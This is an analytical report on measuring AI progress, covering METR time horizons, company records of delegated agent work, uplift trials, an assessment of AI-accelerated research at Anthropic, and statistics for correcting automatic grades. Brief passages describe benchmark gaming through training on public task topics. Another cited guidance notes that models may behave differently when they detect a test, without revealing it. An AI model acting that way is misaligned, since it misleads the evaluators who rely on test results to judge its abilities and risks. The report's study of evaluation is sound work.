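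The rapid growth in METR's data so far is compatible with either a later slowdown or a further acceleration. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to the data. The curves predicted left-out results about equally well, but their forecasts of later growth differed widely.

Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. Part of the disagreement is about what "80%" refers to. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing each of four out of five tasks of a certain length and a 10% chance of passing the fifth. Its chance of passing a typical task of that length is 95%, but its chance on a randomly chosen one is only 78%. METR (2026), a note on the limits of time horizons, adds that the fitted curve has too few parameters to estimate the 80% horizon independently. A model that gets better at very hard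 tasks can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is safer for comparing levels, though a user who needs reliable work would care more about the 80% horizon.

The trend could also be inflated because it rests on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) notes that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered for leading models in 2025. The topics of the tasks were public, so a developer could have lengthened a model's horizon by training it on similar problems, even unintentionally. Such training would raise scores on checkable tasks but do little for judgment, so it could account for part of any growth in the lag.

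### The objection that the tasks are unrealistic

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He starts from five differences between METR's tasks and real ones that Kwa and colleagues had listed themselves:

- The tasks have automatic scoring, which limits the need for value judgments.
- The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with other agents.
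- Few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them.

No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the tasks as well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Naam thinks that requiring a test to be machine-marked will select for clear-cut tasks over messy ones.

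METR mostly agrees. In its guide, it calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour and notes that performance drops substantially under holistic grading. Both sides therefore accept that the time horizon overstates how much ordinary work a model can do, but they disagree about how much the growth of the horizon means.

METR argues in its defence that exponential growth soon makes up for errors in the length of its measured horizons. If they were ten times too long, models would need 3.3 more doublings to reach any given true horizon. That would take almost two years at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported, or about one year at 3.6 months, so a forecast for the next decade would hardly change.

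This defence works only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks, and Witkin argues that it isn't. The people METR timed worked without much background knowledge, and he suspects that true specialists would save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose that METR's horizon rises from one hour to ten, but specialists would need only 30 minutes for the one-hour tasks and two hours for the ten-hour tasks. The horizon in specialists' time would then grow fourfold instead of tenfold. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become six months, and the error would keep growing.

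METR has seen an uneven error of this kind. When Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, they found a shorter doubling time than on their own tasks. They attributed the difference to the benchmark's time estimates, which were too low, especially for easy tasks. This made early models look weaker than they were and growth look faster. Uneven errors can therefore distort a trend, although nobody has shown that they affect METR's own trend in the same way.

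Witkin also presents evidence about how people were timed. METR paid its contractors $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly, and only the fastest person on each task got a speed bonus. At $75 an hour and an average time of four hours, that bonus would be $300. Finishing an hour early would cost a contractor $75 in pay, so it would be worthwhile only if it raised their chance of the bonus by at least 25 percentage points. With about three people per task, that seems possible for someone close to the lead but unlikely for anyone far behind. The scheme may well have lengthened some times, but there is no clear reason to expect a larger error on long tasks.

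Time spent on instructions is a more certain source of uneven error. In recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues saw that people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This time is a poor measure of a task's difficulty, and it may partly explain the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. It inflates short times most, whereas a lack of expertise may inflate long ones most, so the two errors could partly cancel out.

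Witkin also doubts that similar trends in other fields support METR. In a reply to readers of his article in Transformer, he writes that many of the other benchmarks rely on guesses of how long tasks take people, use tasks as unrealistic as METR's, and cover skills for which developers train their models intensively. Agreement among them could therefore come from shared errors. This is a strong argument against using those benchmarks as evidence about judgment, but a weaker one against the trend on checkable tasks, because gains in coding and mathematics are real even when they come from intensive training.

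Faulty human times can't explain why new models pass tasks that older models failed, or why models now match skilled people who attempt the same tasks, so the conclusion that METR's data show almost nothing goes too far. Memorised solutions could contribute to both results, and Witkin estimates that about a third of the main group of tasks he examined had public solutions. Models have less opportunity to rely on memorised solutions in METR's newest and longest tasks, unless those solutions leak too.

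A commenter on *Against the METR graph* suggested settling the matter with concrete predictions. Witkin's claim about specialists would be a good one to test. METR could time people who know a project well on short and long tasks from it, to see whether their advantage over contractors grows with task length. The existing comparison, in which METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster, covers too few tasks to show a pattern.

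### How much carries over

The premise comes in several strengths, and a capability claim may need only a weak one:

| Version of the premise | What it allows someone to infer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal level | A model with a 27-hour horizon can do 27-hour tasks that need judgment half the time | Against |
| Equal rate | Tenfold growth in the horizon means similar progress in judgment | Mixed, and mostly indirect |
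| Same direction | A model that is much better at checkable tasks is probably better at judgment too | In favour |

The lower success on messier tasks and the poor ratings of AI-designed evaluations are both evidence against AI being equally capable on checkable and open-ended tasks. Strict judging is especially unlikely to explain the lower success on messier tasks, because the same kind of automatic grader scored both the clean and the messy tasks. The exact size of the difference in capability is unknown, and it probably varies as much among open-ended tasks as among checkable ones.

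AI could still be improving at the same rate on checkable tasks and on tasks that need judgment. The results from 2025 favour this view, but they come from checkable tasks and from models that had received less of the training most likely to break the link between the two. Epoch AI's findings suggest a divergence since then, but they don't cover any open-ended work. Claims that judgment is keeping pace, or that it is falling further behind, rely more on an assumption about training than on measurement.

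The weakest version of the claim, that the two kinds of progress happen together, has the best support. Models improved at designing evaluations over the same year in which their time horizons rose, and their success on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects also rose steeply. This doesn't prove that progress on checkable tasks caused the other gains, since bigger models, better tools and direct training on open-ended work could have improved both. The cause matters less for a forecast as long as developers keep improving all of these together. It would matter much more if a developer put most of its effort into training with automatic rewards, because time horizons on checkable tasks could then rise quickly while judgment hardly changed.

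To measure properly how fast models improve on open-ended tasks, testers would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models and have the same experts judge all the results. The experts should see old and new work mixed and unlabelled, because their standards can rise as they get used to better models. If they also judged work by people with different amounts of experience, testers could report, for instance, that models had moved from the level of a new graduate to that of someone with three years' experience. They could then compare that change with the growth of the time horizon over the same period.

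## What records of AI use in real work show

Benchmark designers choose the tasks and test conditions, so a good score can be a poor guide to performance on work that somebody needs done. Records of real work, such as the jobs that OpenAI researchers give to coding agents on the company's own code, are the most direct test of whether a benchmark's tasks and conditions match those of real work. But these records have a bias of their own, because people decide which jobs to give to agents and usually have some idea of what agents can do.

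### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI explained its method in a post of 6 September 2026, two months before it published the 46% figure. It grouped tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents by the estimated time a person would need to do them. An AI classifier then judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. It counted anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

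The November post used an updated method, so its figures don't continue the September series. EconoTimes gives these rates of success without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates differ even more between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the lower rate as stumbling on core software engineering.

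How easily the work can be checked doesn't explain the difference well. A programmer can test whether serving code gives the right output and time how fast it runs, while deciding whether a training run looks unhealthy takes some judgment. Serving code may be harder because it depends closely on the company's own hardware and systems. The monitoring tasks may also have been shorter, since both rates combine tasks of different lengths.

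Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the record more like a benchmark, because the classifier can determine the outcome of more of the checkable tasks than of the open-ended ones. When an agent repairs a program, the log usually shows whether the program then ran, but when a researcher asks for ideas for an experiment, the log may contain only a list of ideas and a thank-you.

Excluding uncertain outcomes also leaves a wide margin of error. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, the classifier counts 322 successes, 378 failures and 300 uncertain outcomes. The reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. In its September description of the method, OpenAI doesn't state how many tasks it left out.

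### Selection in delegated work

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better models may not account for the whole rise from 23% to 46%. This effect could be large. If 30% of tasks were monitoring and 70% were serving code, the two kinds of work with the most extreme success rates, the average would be 41%. With the proportions reversed, the same model would average 63%. That 22-point difference is about as large as the rise OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours. The real mix has many more kinds of work and probably changed less, but it did change. In September, OpenAI reported that agents' work on monitoring and technical help had grown notably since January.

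Changes in delegation can also hide progress. In this invented example, a team has 100 tasks:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Old model's success rate | New model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 60% | 85% |
| Medium | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| Hard | 30 | 5% | 20% |

The recorded success rate can fall even when a new model is better at every kind of task, because people give it harder work. For example, a team might give its old model only the 40 easy tasks out of 100 and record a success rate of 60%, then give the new model all 100 and record 55%. The new model completes 55 tasks, compared with 24 for the old one. OpenAI's researchers began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks during 2026, which would have lowered the success rate in this way. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of the effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

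Some people also contribute far more to the record than others. In October, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices, compared with $23,000 for a researcher at the 90th percentile. Fortune (2026) reports that a few users seem comfortable working with many agents, while most are more hesitant. A success rate averaged over tasks therefore mostly reflects the heaviest users, who have probably learned which tasks to delegate and how to explain them.

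This selection matters little for judging how well agents do the work people already give them, but it matters much more for claims about the work people keep for themselves. For example, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced in September, so the record contains very little evidence about how well they plan.

OpenAI also chose the classifier, the categories and the periods, and outsiders can't repeat the count because the sessions are private. The company sells coding agents, so it has a reason to present them well, though a 75% failure rate on serving code reflects poorly on them.

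### Google's code changes

Google published figures about its own work in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One sentence of guidance counts as steering, and a complete rewrite might too, so the 88% figure is not the rate at which AI failed.

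The remaining 12% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46% either, because Google counted code changes, while OpenAI counted delegated tasks of a certain length whose outcome was clear. A company could let agents finish half of the tasks it delegates and still have a person involved in most of its code changes.

Google also found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, since its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI could still have contributed, because improvements may have been getting harder to find at the same time. Koray Kavukcuoglu, an executive at the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, later gave AI more credit. In an interview published on 29 November, he described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

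### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam converted the companies' records into time horizons to compare them with benchmark results. His ratio is

$$R = \frac{h_{80}\text{ predicted from benchmarks}}{h_{80}\text{ inside the company}}$$

where $h_{80}$ is the 80% horizon. For the top of the fraction, he starts from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. He then estimates the METR time horizon that a model with that score should have. When he matches the models on both sides, Naam gets a ratio of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

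The ratios are much larger when he uses the leading models of 1 September instead. He estimates their 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate of the internal horizon for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. That works out to internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

OpenAI's published rates give a similar figure. If we place the 46% and 35% at the middle of their time bands and draw METR's kind of curve through them, the slope is about 0.66, the 50% horizon is 2.2 hours, and the 80% horizon is 16 minutes. Naam's 12 minutes is a reasonable estimate, but it is uncertain because 80% is far from the two published rates. If the 35% had been 33%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and if it had been 37%, it would be between 9 and 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours.

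The ratio is much smaller at 50% success, about 12 to 1. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on checkable tasks, compared with 2.2 hours in OpenAI's record. As tasks get longer, success inside OpenAI falls more gradually than on a curve with a slope of 1. Agents also fail a fair number of short tasks, which lowers the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon.

The same choice affects Naam's argument that the gap is widening. He points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts he criticises predicted. The same calculation with the March rates gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes, so it rose by only about a quarter in seven months. But the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months. That is still fast, though slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, and changes in delegation could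 have raised or lowered the growth rate.

Naam discusses three objections in an addendum. One is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, which is a reasonable objection to the ratios of 133 and 177. With a slope of 1, METR's 27 hours at 50% success corresponds to about 6.75 hours at 80%, a quarter of Naam's 26.7 hours. Dividing 6.75 hours by his 12 minutes gives 34, almost the same as his ratio for matched models. That lower ratio doesn't seem to depend much on the ECI, although METR's 80% horizons are themselves uncertain.

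Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could inflate the difference when comparing the industry's best benchmark results with one company's internal work, but not when comparing results from the same models. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so Anthropic would also have to be 18 months ahead, at METR's recent doubling rate, to account for it.

Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because, he writes, the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself made some of the ratings. Nobody can convert this figure into a time horizon, because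 it measures a share of work and not the length of task at which Claude succeeds.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Benchmark makers try to remove tasks that nobody could do, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work. If 10% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the others would be about 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, it would be 44 minutes, and even a perfect agent could succeed on at most 80% of all tasks. Impossible tasks can explain a large part of the ratio at 80% success, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

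The ratio also depends on whose time counts as human time. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff to repair METR's software. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the code, 12 minutes of their time could equal one to three and a half hours of a contractor's. That difference alone would reduce a ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7. OpenAI specifies only the time "a human" would take, so the right correction is unknown.

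Naam's comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon doesn't measure the length of the jobs an agent can finish alone inside a company. The size of the gap is uncertain, since other reasonable choices reduce the factor from 33 to less than 10. The comparison doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because a model can have a 27-hour horizon on self-contained, checkable tasks and still fail at half of the two-hour jobs that researchers give it.

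### Output, speed and unassisted success

Company records often combine three quantities. Output is how much code people and agents write, or how many experiments they run. Speed is how much sooner a given result arrives. Unassisted success is the share of tasks that an agent finishes without help. Any one can rise while another stays the same.

OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI. The publication notes that running time is little indication of the quality of the work. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI says its computing capacity had also grown, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

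More output in one part of the work may do little for the speed of the whole. If AI makes a share $a$ of the work $k$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}$$

If coding takes 40% of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project goes 1.56 times faster. Even if coding were instant, the project would go only 1.67 times faster. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

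Unassisted success doesn't determine speed either. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, that writing the request and checking the result take half an hour together, and that the person starts again from scratch if the agent fails. With a success rate of 46%, the average time is

$$0.5 + (1 - 0.46)\times 3 \approx 2.1 \text{ hours}$$

The agent saves almost a third of the time, although it fails more often than it succeeds. If writing the request and checking the result took two hours instead, the average would be 3.6 hours, which is longer than the three hours the person would take alone. An agent that always needed one five-minute correction would have an unassisted success rate of zero but would cut the task to about 35 minutes.

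Help of this kind is common. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. A count of unassisted successes would have excluded those tasks. OpenAI also announced in the post that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a few days. The low unassisted rates don't contradict this claim, because it allows for human direction.

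### Trials with software developers

METR measured speed directly in a randomized trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, so they couldn't reserve AI for the tasks that suited it. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The result describes the tools of early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. But the developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points, as METR (2026) recalls in a survey of AI use, and that mistake is a reason for caution about OpenAI's own survey. In that survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the latest coding agents. This answer shows how much researchers value agents, but it is weak evidence of how much time agents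 save.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part before (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand.

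A few such tasks can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has six tasks that take four hours with or without AI, and four that take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will show no effect. Over all ten tasks, AI would cut the time from 104 hours to 32. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so the real error is probably much smaller than in this example. But the selection very likely made AI look less useful than it was. In its progress report, METR takes the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially.

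Randomization had kept selective use of AI from biasing the first trial, but it couldn't correct for tasks that developers never submitted to the second. Tasks had also become difficult to time, because people worked on something else while an agent ran. And the work itself could change, since some developers wrote a different amount of tests or documentation with AI than without it.

Studies can avoid the effects of people choosing their own tasks by giving everyone the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study from November in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight,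 a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it compares two models but doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI. The task was also checkable, since the script can be scored by timing it. The design solves the selection problem, but it again raises the question of whether the chosen task represents real research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR also studied whether AI was speeding up a whole company's research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

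METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI and included unreleased models. Its main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

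Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't account for the acceleration, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of it. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without the additional help from AI. But METR had no comparable company without AI to measure against, and it thinks other factors contributed more in late 2025.

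Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR says it could still freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts removed. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

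That judgment can differ from the company's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The assessment concerns real research, but its main measure of the results is an index of benchmark scores. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If Anthropic's newer training methods raise those scores faster than they improve judgment, its models could be improving twice as fast on checkable tasks but less than twice as fast on open-ended work.

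## How to weigh the two kinds of result

Benchmarks, expert judgments and company records can all be accurate about the same model and still seem to conflict, because they are evidence about different claims. One verified proof is enough to show that a model can find a proof, but an employer who wants to give a model a job needs to know how often it succeeds. The weight a result deserves therefore depends on the claim and on how serious a mistake about it would be.

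### Four claims and the cost of a mistake

Let $C_1$ be the cost of relying on a false claim and $C_2$ the cost of ignoring a true one. If the claim has a probability $p$ of being true, relying on it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_1$ and ignoring it has an expected cost of $p\,C_2$. Relying on it is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

If relying on a false claim about a model's capability is as harmful as rejecting a true one, the claim is worth relying on when it is just over 50% likely to be true. If relying on a false claim is 19 times as harmful, the probability needs to be at least 95%. The same test result can therefore be enough for a researcher to try a model but not for a hospital to depend on it.

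| Claim | Strongest support | What could refute it | Costlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system can do this at least once | One success that a sound check confirms | Almost nothing; many failures only make it less likely | Usually overlooking a real ability |
| It does this reliably | Many successes on varied, representative tasks | A few failures | Usually believing it too early |
| It can replace a worker | Trials of the whole job that count human help | Failure at a part the job can't do without | Depends on who is deciding |
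| It cannot do something dangerous | Failure at easier, necessary steps despite strong elicitation | One success | Believing it when it is false |

Success on a checkable task, as with the 3SUM algorithm, is the best evidence that a system can do something at least once. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model fails all of 30 independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is still almost 10%. Overlooking an ability is usually a worse mistake than wrongly crediting a system with one, because a good check soon exposes a false claim, while people seldom look for an ability they think they have ruled out.

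Reliability takes far more evidence. Testers need about 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time. Two failures in the first ten tries would practically refute the claim, since a 99% reliable system has only a 0.4% chance of doing that badly. The tries should also be on different tasks, because an agent's repeated runs at one task tend to have the same outcome. And the grader has to be more accurate than the system, because if 2% of passes are false, no number of passes can establish 99% reliability.

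Some tasks require much more reliability than others. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts an autopilot, which may be useless unless it is nearly perfect, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative. Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% would make a system that searches for new proofs much more useful, but a system that lands aircraft would still be useless.

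Judged results on whole jobs are the most important evidence for the claim that a system can replace a worker, and the time needed to check the system's work can matter as much as its success rate. Suppose a job consists of 40 one-hour tasks a week and an agent gets 36 of them right, but nobody can tell which four are wrong without checking. If each check takes 45 minutes, checking all 40 and redoing four takes 34 hours, and the employer still needs someone who can do the job. High scores on checkable tasks are therefore most relevant to jobs where the employer can also check the work automatically.

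Whether it is worse to believe too early or too late that AI can replace workers depends on who is deciding. A company that dismisses its staff too early may lose knowledge that takes years to rebuild, whereas waiting would lose it a few months of savings. A government preparing for unemployment could lose more by believing the claim too late.

The claim that a system cannot do something dangerous is the hardest to support, because it covers every way of running the system. If a system fails all 60 of 60 independent tries, its true success rate could still be about 5%, which would give an attacker with 100 tries a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Failure at an easier step that the dangerous task requires is stronger evidence, since a model that can't write a simple working program won't write a sophisticated attack. That evidence is no longer available once the model can do the easier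 steps. Low scores on ordinary office work give almost no reassurance, because those tests weren't designed to elicit the dangerous ability.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends average accuracy for describing typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members. It also recommends recording whether the model's safeguards were on. According to the guidance, models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and a model can detect this without saying so in its output.

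### Correcting automatic scores with an expert audit

Evaluators often have a cheap automatic score for every task but can pay experts to judge only some of the results. If they rely on the automatic score, they keep its errors. If they use only the expert verdicts, they have a small sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method that uses both. For averages, it is a form of what survey statisticians have long called the difference estimator. Applied to an AI test, it has four steps:

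1. Score a large number of tasks, $N$, automatically.
2. Draw another $n$ tasks at random from the same pool, and have both the automatic grader and experts score them.
3. For each of these $n$ tasks, subtract the automatic verdict from the expert verdict, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0.
4. Add the average difference to the automatic pass rate on the $N$ tasks.

In symbols, with $f$ for the automatic verdict and $Y$ for the expert verdict,

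$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{f}_N + \overline{(Y-f)}_n, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n}}$$

Suppose a test suite passes 72% of 1,000 results, and evaluators audit 100 more, of which 70 passed and 30 failed. Experts reject 27 of the passes and accept 2 of the fails. The differences are then −1 for 27 tasks, +1 for 2 and 0 for 71, which average −0.25. The corrected estimate is 72% minus 25 points, or 47%. The variance of the differences is $0.29 - 0.25^2 = 0.2275$, so the standard error is

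$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.2275}{100}} \approx 0.050$$

or 5.0 percentage points. The experts accepted 45 of the 100 audited results, and that figure alone also has a standard error of 5.0 points. The 1,000 automatic scores have added nothing.

The outcome is different if the tests are better and experts reject only 8 of the 70 passes:

| | Weaker tests | Better tests |
|---|---|---|
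| Passes that experts reject | 27 of 70 | 8 of 70 |
| Fails that experts accept | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Correction to the 72% | −25 points | −6 points |
| Corrected estimate | 47% (standard error 5.0) | 66% (standard error 3.4) |
| Audit alone | 45% (standard error 5.0) | 64% (standard error 4.8) |

Using the better tests alongside the expert audit is as precise as having experts judge about 200 results without the tests. But even a million automatic scores would lower the standard error only to 3.1 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 audited results.

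As a rule of thumb from the formula, the simple method improves on the audit alone only if the share of automatic passes that experts accept and the share of automatic fails that they accept differ by more than 50 percentage points. The threshold rises to 55 points when the audit is a tenth of the size of the automatic sample, as it is here. The difference is 55 points for the weaker tests (61% against 7%) and 82 for the better ones. In the METR study of code changes, maintainers accepted about 39% of the changes that passed the tests and almost none of those that failed, so using the simple method to add test scores to the maintainers' verdicts would have made the estimate less precise.

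*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) avoids this problem by giving the automatic scores only as much weight as the data justify. It multiplies each automatic verdict by a number $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate uses the audit alone, and when $\lambda$ is 1, the estimate is the same as the simple method's. For the weaker tests, the best value is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 46% with a standard error of 4.4 points. For the better tests, tuning $\lambda$ reduces the standard error from 3.4 points to 3.2, so evaluators have little reason to use the simple method in either case.

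The audit must be a random sample. Suppose reviewers using the better tests instead picked 100 suspicious runs and rejected 30 that had passed. The formula would give 42%, although the true rate might be close to 66%. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) adds that the grader must be independent of the audited data. If evaluators adjust an automated judge until it agrees with the experts on certain tasks, and then audit it on those same tasks, the judge will look too accurate and the margin of error will be too small.

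Evaluators also have to measure the correction again for each new model. For the Remote Labor Index's automated judge, a correction based on older models would have been close to zero, but the judge was far too lenient with GPT-5.5. Small audits can also understate uncertainty. If the experts agree with all 100 automatic verdicts, the formula adds no uncertainty for the correction, but the grader could still be wrong on about 3% of tasks.

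The method estimates what these experts would decide about tasks from this pool, so it can't correct mistakes that the experts share. Evaluators can extend it to reports or designs by using a language model as a judge, but where nothing can score the work automatically, they have only the expert verdicts. An audit of software repairs also provides no information about business strategy.

Comparisons between models need a further adjustment because evaluators often choose the next pair to compare after seeing earlier results. Most versions of the method assume they don't. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version that ranks models and allows such choices.

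### Capability has no equal units

An accurate success rate still doesn't show how much more capable one system is than another. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the usual classification of scales to AI. An ordinal scale gives only an order. An interval scale also has equal steps, as in Celsius, where going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 30 to 40. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, so that "twice as much" makes sense. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is reliably better than ordinal.

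He argues that a score has to measure some ability evenly, and that the ability has to match what people care about. A pupil with six right answers out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one with four, but not 50% better. These two links can be loose if the scores are only used to rank, but both must be almost exact to compare the sizes of differences.

Elo ratings deal with the first step but not the second. An extra 100 points always multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. But a model that beats another in 99.9% of programming contests, or odds of about 1,000 to 1, may just make fewer small mistakes, and few people would call it a thousand times better at programming.

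*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\alpha_b = 1$, going from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% takes two. That ratio depends on the logistic curve. On a straight line, the second step would be about 1.65 times as large as the first, and according to Lewis, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data about equally well.

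He considers that choice fairly minor, since it hardly changes the overall trend. He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the index can rank models but can't measure the distance between them. An early version estimated that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many users had found the later jump less impressive, and the index can't be used to check independently which view was right.

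Time horizons have real units, but the units are human time. Lee calculates that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, because three hours is 5,400 times two seconds. Lewis uses Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to show why that figure can't be a ratio of capability. The two models' horizons were 293 and 719 minutes, so if minutes measured capability, the step between them would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The same step is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

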